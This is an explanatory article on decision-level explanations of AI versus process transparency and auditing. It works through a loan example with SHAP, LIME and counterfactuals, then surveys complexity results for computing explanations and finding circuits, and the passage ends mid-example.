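# Explaining AI decisions and auditing how AI systems are made: what each can achieve

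## Explaining a decision and auditing how the system was made

Banks, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who do. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules written by developers. The resulting model turns the facts of a new case into a score, a category or a yes or no. Neural networks, which include many of the most capable models, are hard to follow even for someone who can see every calculation. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), this is because there are too many calculations for a person to survey and any individual calculation is hard to interpret. Someone who is denied a loan or a job because of such a model may find nobody who can explain why.

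There are two main ways to make such a decision answerable. The first is a decision-level explanation, which is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. The second is to let others inspect how the system was made. This involves process transparency, which means information about how people designed, trained, tested and governed the system, and auditability, which means that an independent party can check the system and its development process against stated standards.

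### The British guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, produced *Explaining decisions made with AI* for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. It has separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers. Its central distinction, set out in the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, is between process-based and outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good governance and best practice throughout the design and use of its system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision in everyday language. The guidance applies this distinction to six types of explanation.

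| Type | Process-based content | Outcome-based content |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation chose and set up a model that people can interpret | Which factors led to this result, and how they apply to this person |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable at each stage, from design to use | How to ask for a human review, and whom to contact |
| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and how staff checked their quality | Which data went into this decision, and from which sources |
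| Fairness | Which measures against bias the developers chose, and how the tests came out | How the system treated similar people |
| Safety and performance | How the developers measured accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Assurance that the system ran reliably in this case, with its general error rates |
| Impact | How the organisation assessed effects on people and society | What the possible results would mean for this person |

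The right-hand column contains less than it appears to. The ICO concedes that a responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, entirely process-based. It also concedes that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, so what the applicant gets under "safety and performance" is largely a statistic about everybody.

A process-based explanation is also not an audit, because it is the organisation's own account of its conduct. The ICO lists auditors and external reviewers among the possible audiences for explanations, along with affected people and the staff who deal with them, but there is no audit until someone independent checks the account.

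The wording may change, because the ICO put the joint guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO's consultation draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is to inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), does not expect that code to take effect until 2027. The ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

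*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes between transparency, explainability and auditability, which people often confuse. It defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and context of use. Explainability means making those processes understandable to humans, often in real time. A system is auditable if someone independent can evaluate it systematically against predefined standards, whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. In practice, a system can have one of these properties and lack another. A company that publishes the billions of numbers inside a neural network is being transparent, but it hasn't explained how the network reaches its decisions. A lender might show inspectors everything under a confidentiality agreement while telling the public very little. A simple scoring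 rule that any applicant can follow becomes hard to audit if the lender deletes the data behind it. However, the properties are not fully separate, since the paper also lists the lack of explainability among the main technical barriers to auditing.

### One refused loan

A small example shows what the main kinds of decision-level explanation contain. Suppose a lender's model approves an application if the applicant has a high income and a clean credit record, or if the applicant offers collateral, meaning property that the lender can take if the borrower stops paying:

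approve = (high income AND clean record) OR collateral

One applicant has a high income, a bad record and no collateral. The model refuses the loan.

A model written like this is inherently interpretable, meaning that its own structure serves as the explanation. The formula is also a global explanation because it covers the model's behaviour on all possible inputs, whereas a local explanation covers one input. If the lender has instead trained a neural network that behaves in exactly this way, but nobody can read the rule from its internal numbers, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained.

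A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to inform people about automated decisions without explaining the model's internal workings. The refused applicant has two counterfactuals, because the model would have approved the loan with either a clean record or collateral. A lower income would have made no difference. Where inputs are continuous, such as income in pounds, a program searches for a nearby input that gets the opposite output, and somebody has to define "nearby". Somebody also has to choose which counterfactuals to report. A lender that mentions only the collateral is telling the truth but leaves out an option the applicant might have preferred.

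A sufficient reason is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same output whatever the other features are. For this applicant, the smallest one is "bad record and no collateral", because the model refuses anyone with both, whatever their income. Neither fact is enough alone, since the model approves applicants with a bad record if they offer collateral, and applicants without collateral if they have a high income and a clean record. A decision can have more than one minimal sufficient reason. An approved applicant with a high income, a clean record and collateral has two: the collateral alone, and the high income together with the clean record.

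Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The formula averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join, and SHAP treats the features as the participants.

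The calculation needs a baseline, a population against which to compare the applicant. Take a uniform one, in which all eight combinations of income, record and collateral are equally likely. The model approves five of the eight, so before anything is known about the applicant the expected output is 5/8. The actual output is 0. SHAP divides the difference, 0 − 5/8, among the three features. Write v(S) for the average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest vary over the baseline. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is a sum over every set S that leaves i out:

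φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orderings, so the sum for income fits in a table. Each row shows one order for revealing the applicant's features, with the average output just before and just after income is revealed.

| Order of revealing | Before income | After income | Change |
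|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, collateral | 5/8 | 3/4 | +1/8 |
| Income, collateral, record | 5/8 | 3/4 | +1/8 |
| Record, income, collateral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Collateral, income, record | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Record, collateral, income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collateral, record, income | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes add up to 1/2, and a sixth of that is +1/12. The same procedure gives −7/24 for the record and −5/12 for the collateral. The three values add up to 2/24 − 7/24 − 10/24 = −15/24 = −5/8, as they should.

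Income gets a positive value even though it has no effect on this model's output for anyone with a bad record. All of its credit comes from orderings in which income becomes known before the record does. Missing collateral gets more of the blame than the bad record, although correcting either one would have been enough. The values also depend on the baseline, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the lender compares the applicant only with people who have no collateral, and keeps the other features uniform, the starting point falls to 1/4 and the values become +1/8 for income, −3/8 for the record and 0 for collateral.

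LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, also produces a number for each feature, but calculates it differently. A program makes altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They depend heavily on how quickly a copy's influence falls as it becomes less like the original. If all eight combinations count equally, the applicant's income gets +1/4, the record −1/4 and the collateral −3/4, and the formula predicts 1/4 for the applicant, to whom the model gives 0. If nearly all the weight falls on the applicant and the three copies that differ in one feature, the numbers become 0, −1 and −1, and the formula matches the model at those four points.

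So a single refusal by a very simple model has several correct explanations, and they differ on whether income mattered. Each is for a slightly different question, and an applicant who receives only one may not know which question it is for.

With three yes-or-no features, anyone can check an explanation against the formula. A large neural network has no such formula to check against, so experiments are needed to test an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the same problem. They can produce a self-explanation, a verbal account of why they gave an output, and many write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the answer. Either may read well without being faithful. Whether people understand an explanation is a separate question. One test is forward simulation, in which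 a person who has seen the explanation predicts what the model will output.

### What an auditor would ask for

An auditor who visits the same lender may have little interest in this one applicant. The process-based half of the ICO's guidance, together with the documents and records that Verma and colleagues regard as conditions for an audit, suggests requests like these:

- Where did the credit records, income figures and past loan results come from, who vetted the data that the lender bought from others, and did the people in the data resemble the people who now apply?
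- Who decided that the model should use these three features, what counts as a "bad" record, which alternatives did the developers consider, and why did they drop them?
- How often did the model refuse people who would have repaid, did that rate differ between groups, and has anyone outside the company repeated the tests?
- Do the logs show, for each application, the data that went in, the decision that came out and any later human review?

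How thoroughly the auditor can check the answers depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system by submitting invented applicants. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Neither kind of access reveals why the developers chose collateral over, say, length of employment, so the auditor needs documents or people willing to answer to find that out.

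### Whether the affected person needs reasons of their own

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues for examining design and process. In his view, calling a system inscrutable is a category error. People built it for a purpose and decided that it was fit for that purpose, so they had reasons that others can demand and test. Kroll distinguishes intensional understanding, which comes from a system's goals, requirements and design, from extensional understanding, which comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects in the world. Neither requires tracing each computation. Engineers in safety-critical fields such as aviation already make strong guarantees about very complex machines by working from properties that must always hold.

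Kroll objects to relying on individual explanations for several reasons. A system produces explanations for its wrong answers just as it does for its right ones, and people who tend to trust machines may find them convincing. An explanation may also describe the mechanism accurately but miss the fault. He imagines a credit model that has learned to use the quality of a borrower's clothes because it correlates with income. A faithful explanation would show that the clothes counted against the applicant, but the lender needed a validation process that rejected the model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

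His most persuasive point is that an explanation of one decision can't show how a system treats a group. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees, which no single arrestee's explanation could have shown. Likewise, with the loan model, if one district's credit records contain far more false entries than the rest, every refused applicant there can receive an accurate explanation, "bad record and no collateral", and nobody will see the pattern until they look at the district as a whole.

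Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, a 2019 essay, reaches a similar position with a comparison from banking. Auditors who examine a bank ask for its accounts. They do not ask for a map of its employees' synapses. The AI researcher counts five useful kinds of explanation:

- an account of the human actions that led to the system's release;
- tests that vary the inputs to see what changes the output;
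- logs of inputs and decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder;
- a system built from parts that people can read, such as logical rules;
- a simpler model fitted to a complicated one.

"Deep explanation", an account of what every weight in a neural network does, is the useless kind. Bryson would require the record of human actions for commercial AI but let vendors decide whether to use readable parts and simpler models, provided that the law holds them responsible for what their systems do. For loan systems, the essay suggests keeping logs for some years.

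Bryson still thinks that probably all AI that interacts with outsiders should let people vary the inputs to find a counterfactual, such as whether a slightly different applicant would have got the loan. Kroll is more critical of explanation and rejects an individual right to it as a remedy for opacity. But he concedes that although information about design almost always exists, the people who need it for a review generally cannot get it, and authorities that do have the evidence may fail to act on it.

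In *The Right to Explanation*, by contrast, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022) starts from the people a decision affects. She argues that they have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their interests to those who decide, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. This interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. Teachers the city dismissed could find no one to explain why.

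Vredenburgh argues that audits are not enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants do not have a father with legal training. Someone who learns that a credit score cost them a job will probably not know that the employer treats the score as a measure of trustworthiness, and is even less likely to know that this measure is doubtful. Evidence of unfairness is of little use to people who cannot recognise it, so in her view they need to know why the decision-maker thought the feature was relevant.

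A plainer argument for telling the applicant something specific is that it can help them spot errors in the data. Suppose the bad record belongs to somebody else with the same name. The model has worked as intended, and the lender's test results may be excellent. The applicant is best placed to notice the mistake, but only after learning that the record counted. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), follows this reasoning for loans: the applicant might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The same draft tells organisations to use systems that can deliver an audit trail of the key decision points, so the regulator evidently considers the two approaches compatible.

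Vredenburgh asks for high-level descriptions of the rules and the reasons for them, along with general facts about what tends to produce a good result, rather than a trace of the particular computation. She thinks free experts could help supply this information. Her example is an Australian welfare system that looked for overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights, and so issued false debt notices to seasonal workers. Anyone who knew the general method could see what was wrong with it. This kind of description is closer to process transparency than to a SHAP value, so her position is closer to Kroll's than the titles of their papers suggest. They still differ over who is owed the information, since Vredenburgh thinks each affected person has a right to it from the decision-maker. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is such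 a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

Other writers judge a system by its results. According to Buijsman, the ethicist Alex London argues that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave patients undiagnosed. Buijsman replies that high-stakes systems rarely act alone, so the decision a person reaches with the system's help is what matters. That decision depends on appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An accurate but opaque system can leave final decisions no better, or even make them worse. Yet Buijsman also accepts that current explanations typically fall short of their supporters' goals. He proposes requiring that humans be able to explain the final decision without reference to the opaque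 system, which would allow such systems to support a decision-maker but not largely replace one.

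## Proofs about the cost of computing an explanation

The loan model has three yes-or-no features, so a lender can answer any question about it by listing all eight possible applicants. Each additional feature doubles the list. With fifty features there are 2⁵⁰ possible applicants, or about 10¹⁵, and a computer that runs the model a billion times a second needs 13 days to try them all. With a hundred features it needs about 40 trillion years. Doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more feature in the same time.

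A cleverer method might not need the list. Computational complexity theory studies which problems have such methods. This matters because a right to a certain kind of explanation is of little use if nobody can compute the explanation.

### Classes of difficulty

Five classes of problem come up in the results on explanations:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If the power is two, doubling the input quadruples the work.
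- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems in which a short piece of evidence proves a "yes", and anyone can check the evidence in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is easy to check, however long it took to find.
- **coNP** contains the problems in which short evidence proves a "no". One approved applicant with a bad record is enough to refute the claim that a model refuses everyone with a bad record.
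- **Σ₂ᵖ**, pronounced "Sigma-2-P", contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response, like a chess move that wins in two whatever the opponent does. Even someone who has the right choice may struggle to confirm it, because they have to rule out every response.
- **#P**, "sharp-P", contains counting problems, which ask how many pieces of evidence there are and not only whether one exists.

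A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class. The hardness results below assume that P and NP differ, or something similar, which most computer scientists believe. They also concern the worst case, so they rule out a method that is fast on every model but not one that is fast on most of the models people use.

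### Four questions about one decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three families of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The first family, decision diagrams, consists of flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which no path repeats a question. Decision trees are one kind of decision diagram. The second family, linear models, compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The third family, neural networks, consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero.

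For each family, the researchers worked out how hard it is to answer four questions about a decision:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change: can changing at most k features flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason: do some k features or fewer guarantee the output? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason: does this particular set of features guarantee the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
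| Counting completions: with some features fixed, how many combinations of the others does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The easy entries rely on simple methods. For a linear model, the method for overturning an approval with the fewest changes ranks the features by how much each one supports the approval, then flips them from the top until the decision changes. For a flowchart, the method works from the bottom up, recording at each question the fewest changes that lead from there to the opposite result.

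Neural networks are at least as hard to explain as the other two families in every row. Finding their smallest sufficient reasons is in the Σ₂ᵖ class because it combines two steps: choosing a set of features, and checking that the output stays the same for every way of filling in the rest. The third row covers the check alone, which is already coNP-complete. An engineer given a proposed reason for a network's refusal therefore has no generally fast way to confirm it, although a single exception would refute it.

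This gives counterfactual explanations a practical advantage. An applicant who is told that collateral would have changed the result can test that with one more run of the model, if the lender allows it. They can't easily test whether a smaller change would also have worked.

### Why the smallest change is hard to find

The proof that minimum change is hard for neural networks is short enough to follow in full. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method for it would also solve an older problem that is known to be NP-complete, called vertex cover. The steps are as follows, with a museum as the example:

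1. A museum has corridors that meet at junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The question is whether k guards can watch all the corridors.
2. Give each junction a yes-or-no feature, with 1 for a guard and 0 for none. If four junctions A, B, C and D lie in a row, three corridors connect them, and the guards cover everything exactly when this formula is true: (A or B) and (B or C) and (C or D).
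3. Turn the formula into a neural network. A unit can compute max(0, s) for any weighted sum s. "A or B" is the same as 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B), and joining three conditions with "and" is the same as adding them up and computing max(0, total − 2). A larger museum needs more units, but the translation always takes polynomial time.
4. Give the network the input with no guards at all. The output is 0. Now ask for the smallest change that makes it 1. The answer is the smallest number of guards, which here is two, at B and C, because no junction touches all three corridors.

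A program that quickly found the smallest change for any neural network could therefore be used to quickly solve the guard problem for any museum, and so every problem in NP.

Nobody trained this network on data, and no bank would use it. The proof shows only that some networks are hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that relying on worst-case analysis is a limitation, and they suggest looking for the features that make a model hard to interpret in practice.

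### Short explanations and small models

Parameterized complexity asks whether a problem becomes manageable when some quantity, such as the length of the explanation or the number of trees in a model, is small. The best result is that the problem is "fixed-parameter tractable", which means that for any fixed value of the quantity, the running time is polynomial in the size of the input, with an exponent that does not depend on that value. A weaker result is that the running time is polynomial for each fixed value, but the exponent grows as the value does.

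*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves the weaker result for minimum change in any model that is quick to run, which includes neural networks. The method is to try every change of up to k features. With fifty yes-or-no features and at most three changes, this requires 20,875 runs of the model, which takes very little time. With up to ten changes, it requires more than ten billion. An applicant is unlikely to want advice to change ten things, so the hardness of minimum change matters little for a lender with a few dozen such features. It matters more for an image with 10,000 pixels, where trying up to three changes requires about 167 billion runs.

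Sufficient reasons have no such shortcut in neural networks, because even checking a proposed reason is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even in a network with a single hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. But depth does affect the minimum change problem. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about complexity classes, this problem is strictly harder for a restricted kind of network with 36 layers than for the same kind with 6.

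Models that people usually call interpretable can also be hard to explain. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the standard example of a readable model. The difficulty comes from requiring the smallest reason. A subset-minimal reason, which no longer guarantees the output if any feature is removed, is easy to find. An algorithm can start with all the features and drop them one at a time as long as the rest still guarantee the output. But the result may be longer than necessary. For the approved applicant with a high income, a clean record and collateral, this method might end with the income and the record, although the collateral alone is enough.

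Ordyniak and colleagues examined when such problems become easy for trees, rule-based models and ensembles, in which many models vote. For a single tree, they found that finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even when that reason is short, because the problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. For each fixed length, however, it takes polynomial time, as does finding a minimum change. Explaining a vote among a few small trees is fixed-parameter tractable. But when many trees vote, even a subset-minimal reason is hard to find, even if every tree is tiny. A random forest, a widely used kind of ensemble, can therefore be hard to explain even when each of its trees is easy to read.

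More surprisingly, sets and lists of if-then rules are harder to explain than decision trees. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard even for a single set of short rules. Readers like these rules because each one is simple, but several rules can together cover a case that none of them covers alone, and a reader has to consider them all to notice this.

Telling a lender that owes people explanations to use an interpretable model is incomplete advice. With a decision tree, the lender can trace an application's path and report the questions on it in almost no time. That path is a sufficient reason for the decision, but it may contain questions that made no difference. If the lender also promises the shortest possible reason, it must solve an NP-hard problem.

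### The cost of exact SHAP values

With fifty features, each SHAP value is a sum over 2⁴⁹ sets, and each term contains two averages of the model's output. With a uniform baseline, each average is a count of completions divided by the number of combinations, so the last row of the table above also applies to SHAP.

Exact SHAP values for a yes-or-no decision are at least as hard to compute as the number of inputs the model accepts, because anyone who has the values can work out that number. Subtracting the sum of the values from the model's output gives the average output, which with a uniform baseline is the share of inputs that the model accepts. For the refused applicant, that is 0 − (−5/8) = 5/8. Counting accepted inputs is #P-hard for neural networks and for linear models with a threshold, so computing exact SHAP values for them is too.

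For linear models, the difficulty of computing SHAP values depends on what the lender wants to explain. If it explains the score before the threshold, and the baseline treats the features as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Computing SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision that follows from the score is #P-hard.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2021) that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing the model's average output. Exact values are therefore feasible to compute for decision trees, but infeasible in the worst case for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. If the features are correlated, the problem can be #P-hard even for a model that just copies one of its inputs.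 It is also #P-hard when the averages are taken over the matching records in a dataset.

In practice, software estimates SHAP values by sampling. In each trial, it picks a random order of features and a random person from the baseline, and gives that person the applicant's values for the features that come before the one being measured. It then runs the model twice, with and without the applicant's value for the measured feature. The average difference between the two outputs approaches that feature's SHAP value as the number of trials grows. For a yes-or-no model, a standard statistical bound implies that about 3,000 trials bring the estimate for one feature within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many features the model has, but the software has to repeat the trials for each feature.

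An error of 0.05 is harmless if the true value is 0.4, but too large to show whether a protected characteristic had a small effect. Sampling also misses rare events. If a network accepts one input in a billion, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain no accepted inputs. Barceló and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently estimate the number of accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks. For a network, the algorithm would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, which is NP-hard.

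Sampling has the same weakness with sufficient reasons. If an engineer fixes the features in a proposed reason, tries 3,000 random combinations of the others and finds no exception, they can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.1% of combinations. This does not guarantee that there are no exceptions, and any that exist may all belong to one small group of people.

### One decision compared with an average over a dataset

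Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) find in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that accepting explanations that hold with a certain probability can make a global explanation much easier to compute than a local one.

For one applicant and a set of features S, their local measure is the probability that a person drawn at random from those in the population who share the applicant's values for S gets the same output. If this probability is at least some threshold, such as 95%, then S is a sufficient reason at that level. The global measure is the average of this probability over all applicants.

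An example adapted from the paper shows why the two behave differently. Suppose a model approves a loan for anyone who has a guarantor or collateral, and all four combinations are equally common. The model approves an applicant who has collateral but no guarantor.

| Features in S | Local measure for this applicant | Global measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Guarantor | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Collateral | 1 | 3/4 |
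| Both | 1 | 1 |

The local measure falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when the guarantor feature is added to S, because this applicant was approved and lacking a guarantor makes approval less likely. The global measure, which averages over the population, never falls when a feature is added. Bassan and colleagues prove that this property, called monotonicity, holds for every model and every population. With yes-or-no features, the rise from adding a feature is a sum of squared differences, so it can't be negative.

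If the measure is monotonic, a simple search reliably finds a subset-minimal explanation. The search starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the measure least, stopping when any further removal would take the measure below the threshold. Monotonicity ensures that removing several of the remaining features at once would also take it below the threshold, so no smaller subset of them is enough. Without monotonicity, removing either of two features might take the measure below the threshold while removing both does not, and the search would stop too early.

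When the population is a fixed dataset, computing the global measure only requires comparing pairs of records. With fifty features and a thousand records, the search needs at most about 1.3 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes, and the network has to run only a thousand times. The computation takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run. For the local version, however, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal reason is NP-hard for neural networks and for ensembles of trees. They also prove both the global and the local result for contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that change the output when they vary.

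The global measures have a second useful property if the features are independent. The measure for contrastive reasons is submodular, meaning that each new feature adds less the more features are already in the set. In the example, letting one feature vary makes two people's outputs differ with probability 1/4, and letting the other vary too adds only 1/8. The measure for sufficient reasons is supermodular, meaning that the gains grow instead. Collateral adds 1/8 on its own but 1/4 once the guarantor is in the set.

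These properties help with the harder task of finding the smallest set. A search that starts with an empty set and adds the most useful feature at each step finds a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For contrastive reasons, the factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. For sufficient reasons, it also depends on how sharply the gains grow. In the local case, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor, even when the dataset has a single record.

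The independence assumption is a serious restriction because real data about people are full of correlated features. Suppose a model uses only income, and income correlates with postcode. The postcode helps to predict the output while the income is unknown but adds nothing once it is known, so the postcode's gain shrinks when the theorem requires it to grow. Bassan and colleagues give a counterexample of this form. Monotonicity does not depend on the assumption, so neither does the result on subset-minimal reasons.

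The comparison between local and global explanations for neural networks also has a problem, because part of the gap comes from which inputs count. The global method uses only records in the dataset. The proof of local hardness uses a dataset with one record, all zeros, and an applicant with all ones, and it runs the network on mixtures of the two, of which there are 2ⁿ for n features. If the local question were also restricted to actual records, the case in the proof, which requires a probability of 100%, would be easy. A set of features would pass if every record that matched the applicant on those features also had the same output. Adding features to a passing set could never make it fail, so the simple search would work. The paper's result for decision trees is a cleaner comparison, because both versions use the same independent features. The local version is NP-hard, while the global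 one is in P.

An auditor could still use the global result to quickly find a set of features that largely determines a network's decisions about a given population, without access to the weights. If the set contains postcode, the auditor knows to ask about it next. However, for several reasons, the result does not show that audits are computationally easy while individual explanations are hard.

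An average agreement of 95% can mean full agreement for nine people in ten and 50% agreement for the tenth, so the global set may explain nothing about a particular refusal. The set also depends on who chose the dataset. Many sets can be equally valid. If a model takes a majority vote of 21 features, for example, there is a threshold at which any 11 of them form a subset-minimal global reason, which makes 352,716 possible reports. A company that wanted to keep one feature out of its report could choose one that omits it.

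Global questions aren't always easier, either. An auditor who wants a guarantee for all possible inputs, rather than an average over a dataset, has to verify properties of the network, which is computationally hard. Most of what the loan auditor asked for, such as where the data came from and who rejected the alternatives, doesn't involve any computation on the model.

### Circuits inside the network

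All the explanations so far refer to the inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain how a network's internal parts compute its output. One aim is to find a circuit, a small group of neurons responsible for some behaviour. The usual test is to disable the rest of the network, for example by setting the other neurons to zero, and check whether the behaviour remains.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit of limited size in the same basic kind of neural network is NP-complete if the circuit has to reproduce the output for one given input. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to do so for all possible inputs. Finding a global circuit is harder than finding a local one here, the reverse of what Bassan and colleagues found, because a global circuit has to match the network on every input and not just on average over a dataset.

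Both versions remain hard even for shallow networks and small circuits. Under standard assumptions, the researchers also ruled out five kinds of approximation, including finding a circuit slightly larger than the smallest and using an algorithm that is right with high probability. Other questions are easy, such as finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another.

A quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest kind of circuit that is also easy to find. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but it may include many that are not. A search algorithm puts the neurons in some order and looks for a point at which disabling one more breaks the behaviour. Each test halves the range, so a thousand neurons need only about ten tests. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing methods, which remove parts one at a time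 and run in polynomial time. These methods are unlikely to find minimal circuits but are well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which can look convincing on the inputs researchers try but fail on others.

One reply to these proofs is that trained networks may be much easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but say that the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is indirect, consisting largely of cases in which circuit-finding methods disagreed or produced unfaithful circuits, and weak methods could fail in the same ways on an easy problem. A stronger reply is that NP-complete problems can often be solved in practice. Programs called SAT solvers handle many large instances, and since finding a circuit for one input is NP-complete, researchers can efficiently translate it into a form that these programs accept. Unless standard assumptions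 are wrong, the version that covers all inputs has no such efficient translation.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably stay close to the full network throughout a small region around given images, which covers more than one input but not all inputs. Their method gives the circuit and the network the same input and uses a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to check that their outputs can never differ by more than a set tolerance within the region. It goes through the network's components one by one and removes each if the proof still succeeds without it. For comparison, they ran the same search but only tested the outputs on sample inputs.

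| Images | Circuits from sampling that held throughout the region | Time per circuit: sampling | Time per circuit: proof | Average size: sampling | Average size: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
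| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The circuits with proofs held in every case, as the proofs guarantee, and were only slightly larger than the circuits from sampling. The circuits from sampling were missing a few components, which made most of them fail under small changes to the image. Each circuit with a proof took between three and fifty minutes to compute, compared with less than a second for each circuit from sampling.

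Whether these circuits are as small as possible also depends on monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues describe a circuit with three parts, two of which cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a third part that works on its own. They prove this can't happen if the guarantee also covers a suitable range of values for the disabled parts of the network.

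Under that condition they can also look for the smallest circuit. They collect small groups of components whose removal breaks the match, then find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each group. This problem is also NP-complete, but solvers can often solve it. The size of this set is a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs the simple search had already found a circuit of that size, so its circuit was the smallest possible.

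These experiments used small networks from the verification literature. The components were single neurons for the digits and whole image filters for the rest. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Researchers can still search for circuits in a large language model by sampling, but they have no comparable proof that the circuits they find would still hold if the input changed slightly.

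## Proofs about how much an explanation can tell its recipient

Even if the lender computes every explanation exactly and reports them honestly, the applicant still has to work out what follows from them. In the loan example, the refused applicant might take income's SHAP value of +1/12 to mean that a lower income would have hurt the application, although the model refuses this applicant at any income.

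According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields is confusing a feature's attribution with the effect of changing that feature.

The opposite mistake is possible too, because a feature can matter and still get a value of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through a model with two yes-or-no features and a numerical output:

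| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

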